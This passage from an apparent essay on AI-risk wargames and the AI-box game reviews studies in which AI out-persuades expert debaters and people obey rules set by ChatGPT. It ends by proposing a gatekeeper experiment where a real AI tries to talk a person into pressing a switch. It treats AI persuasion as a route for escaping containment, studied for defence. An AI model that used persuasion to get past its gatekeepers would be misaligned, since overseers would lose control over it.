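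OpenAI also had reasons to wait that the teams lacked. It can repair the model and release it later, but a team on the final turn had no later chance to deploy. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it was holding back an upgrade rather than its only product. Another incident after the Hugging Face attack would have been damaging. Axios reported in September that a US senator had opened an investigation. GPT-6.1 Astra is also probably not what the designers meant by radically transformative AI. The reward for deploying such a system would be much larger, and so would the fear that a rival might do it first.

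However, companies could hold back models despite competition. OpenAI shelved its new model even though Anthropic launched one, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that month that the company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. He was suggesting at the time that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had an interest in showing that companies can restrain themselves.

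The release of GPT-6 Astra resembles the games more closely. On 1 September OpenAI said the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Two days later the company began releasing it, after limiting access to its most dangerous abilities. In the game, a team either deploys and rolls for safety or waits. OpenAI took a third option and released only part of what the system could do. A designer could easily add that option to the rules.

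The games' finding accurately describes what players did under those rules, but it doesn't hold as a general claim about companies. This difference between the games and OpenAI is consistent with the victory conditions and fixed ending having caused the players' result. It doesn't prove that they did, because OpenAI's situation differed from the game in many other ways.

In September OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. If it fixes the fault before releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, it will have done something no team in the exercises did. The teams' behaviour will look more realistic than it does now if OpenAI instead releases the model unrepaired because a competitor has pulled ahead.

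### A fast chart and the missing start-ups

The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster in the game than they expected in reality because they wanted players to feel that progress might surprise them. Fast progress also kept the game's politics familiar, since less time passed before the most advanced systems arrived. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that, "to our chagrin", the game's faster timeline had by 2024 proved more accurate than their own estimates.

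This is a success for the chart, which was an assumption, but it is not evidence that players behaved realistically. The designers sincerely expected slower progress than occurred, and a teaching device happened to correct for their error. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, both experts and professional forecasters also underestimated how well AI would do on standard tests by 2024. Designers could reasonably include a version of a scenario in which AI advances faster than anyone at the table thinks likely.

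The designers graded their own chart without stating what would have counted as a failure. An outsider could grade it more strictly by listing each technology on the 2020 chart, the earliest year players could reach it, and the year a real system first did the same thing. The list should include technologies that arrived late or not at all. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 would be hard to grade, because the designers had not anticipated it specifically but their game did include sudden enthusiasm for new AI products.

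The game's choice of companies has matched later events less well. Its technology firms were giants such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, while start-ups appeared only as occasional shocks that the facilitator introduced. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledged that by 2024 small start-ups were leading the most innovative work and making the best products.

The designers had a sensible reason for the omission. In the early free-form games, they tried adding other teams and found that those with neither advanced AI research nor the authority to govern it could do little to affect the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, did have advanced AI research. The designers had partly allowed for OpenAI by including Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in it in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. Large firms did remain important because they invested in the start-ups and supplied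 them with computing power.

A player who runs Microsoft has an established business to protect, and may decide differently from someone whose company sells only AI. The pauses of 2026 were mostly decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic, and none of these 43 games gave a company of that kind its own team. New runs could add a team for a start-up that has less money than its rivals and whose investors expect a release.

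### Real AI systems against expert persuaders

Researchers can now study some questions without role-play, by having people interact with a real AI system and measuring what happens. In the AI-box game, a person had to play the AI because no machine in 2002 could hold a persuasive conversation.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. For comparison, some participants had a neutral chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

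The human persuaders were much better than those in most such studies. One group had come through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. Another was made up of elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best performers in these groups could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
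|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI.

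The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing the inaccurate ones.

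The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had long raised funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

These effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

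The AI-box argument assumed that an AI could persuade better than a human who had already succeeded in the game. These measurements show that some AIs can, on the topics tested. The original games may even have understated the danger, because the person playing the AI typed at human speed and so lacked the real systems' main advantage.

A gatekeeper guarding a dangerous system would presumably be harder to persuade than these participants, who had an opinion about a policy but had not been asked to defend it or given a reason to fear changing it. Among those who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

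The results also suggest a safeguard that Yudkowsky's protocol did not cover: a company could limit how much a confined AI writes and how fast. This would probably remove the AI's advantage over a skilled human, but the slowed AI in the experiments still moved people by nearly ten points, about as much as the coached debaters did. The effect fades, but that is less useful because a gatekeeper has to agree only once. It could help if a release required the same person's approval again much later, but the experiments don't show how much of the effect is left after a day or a week.

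### Obeying a rule from ChatGPT

An AI might also get its way by giving an instruction rather than persuading anyone. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people follow a pointless and costly rule more readily when it comes from a person than from an AI.

In one experiment, 977 Americans each saw 20 ten-cent coins on a screen. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus. That took 12 seconds, so obeying cost $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Half the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half read that another participant from the same online platform had chosen it.

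The rule came from ChatGPT for 487 people and from a person for 490. In each group, 313 people obeyed it, or about 64%. Suri and colleagues also ran a test that ruled out a difference larger than 6.7 percentage points. The similarity surprised them because participants felt much less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow participant, with average ratings of 3.9 and 5.7 on an 11-point scale.

Participants may have been respecting the rule itself rather than obeying the AI that set it. In related experiments, people followed such rules at similar rates whether they came from the researchers, a political ally or an opponent. About a third in each group said they would follow the rule no matter how many others disapproved of breaking it.

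The habit of following rules could help keep an AI in its box. The gatekeeper's employer has a rule that the AI must stay in, and an AI trying to leave must get the gatekeeper to break it. The coins experiment had only one rule, so it didn't test whose rule people follow when an AI and an employer disagree. The AI in the experiment also didn't talk to anyone or give reasons, and Suri and colleagues warn that people may react differently when a rule has moral consequences.

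### An experiment with a real gatekeeper

Neither study gave a person control of something that an AI was trying to get and whose loss would harm other people. Researchers could do this safely. For example, they could give each participant a switch for an hour and tell them not to press it, while a real AI tries to get them to press it. If a participant pressed it, the researchers would withhold a £50 donation to a charity. The loss would be modest, but it would be real and fall on somebody else, as it would if a dangerous AI escaped.

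The researchers could randomly vary whether the AI has to write at human speed, whether a second person must agree, and whether the decision takes effect at once or needs confirmation the next day. In some runs, an elite debater could replace the AI. Unlike the AI-box game, this experiment would give every participant the same task and produce a complete set of transcripts, which they could publish with the participants' consent. Some participants should be people who guard things for a living, since survey volunteers may be easier or harder to persuade than they are.

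Such an experiment would measure how often today's systems succeed against these gatekeepers, but it could not show that a box is safe. If 100 participants all refused, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% per conversation, and a confined AI might have many conversations. A more capable system might also succeed more often.
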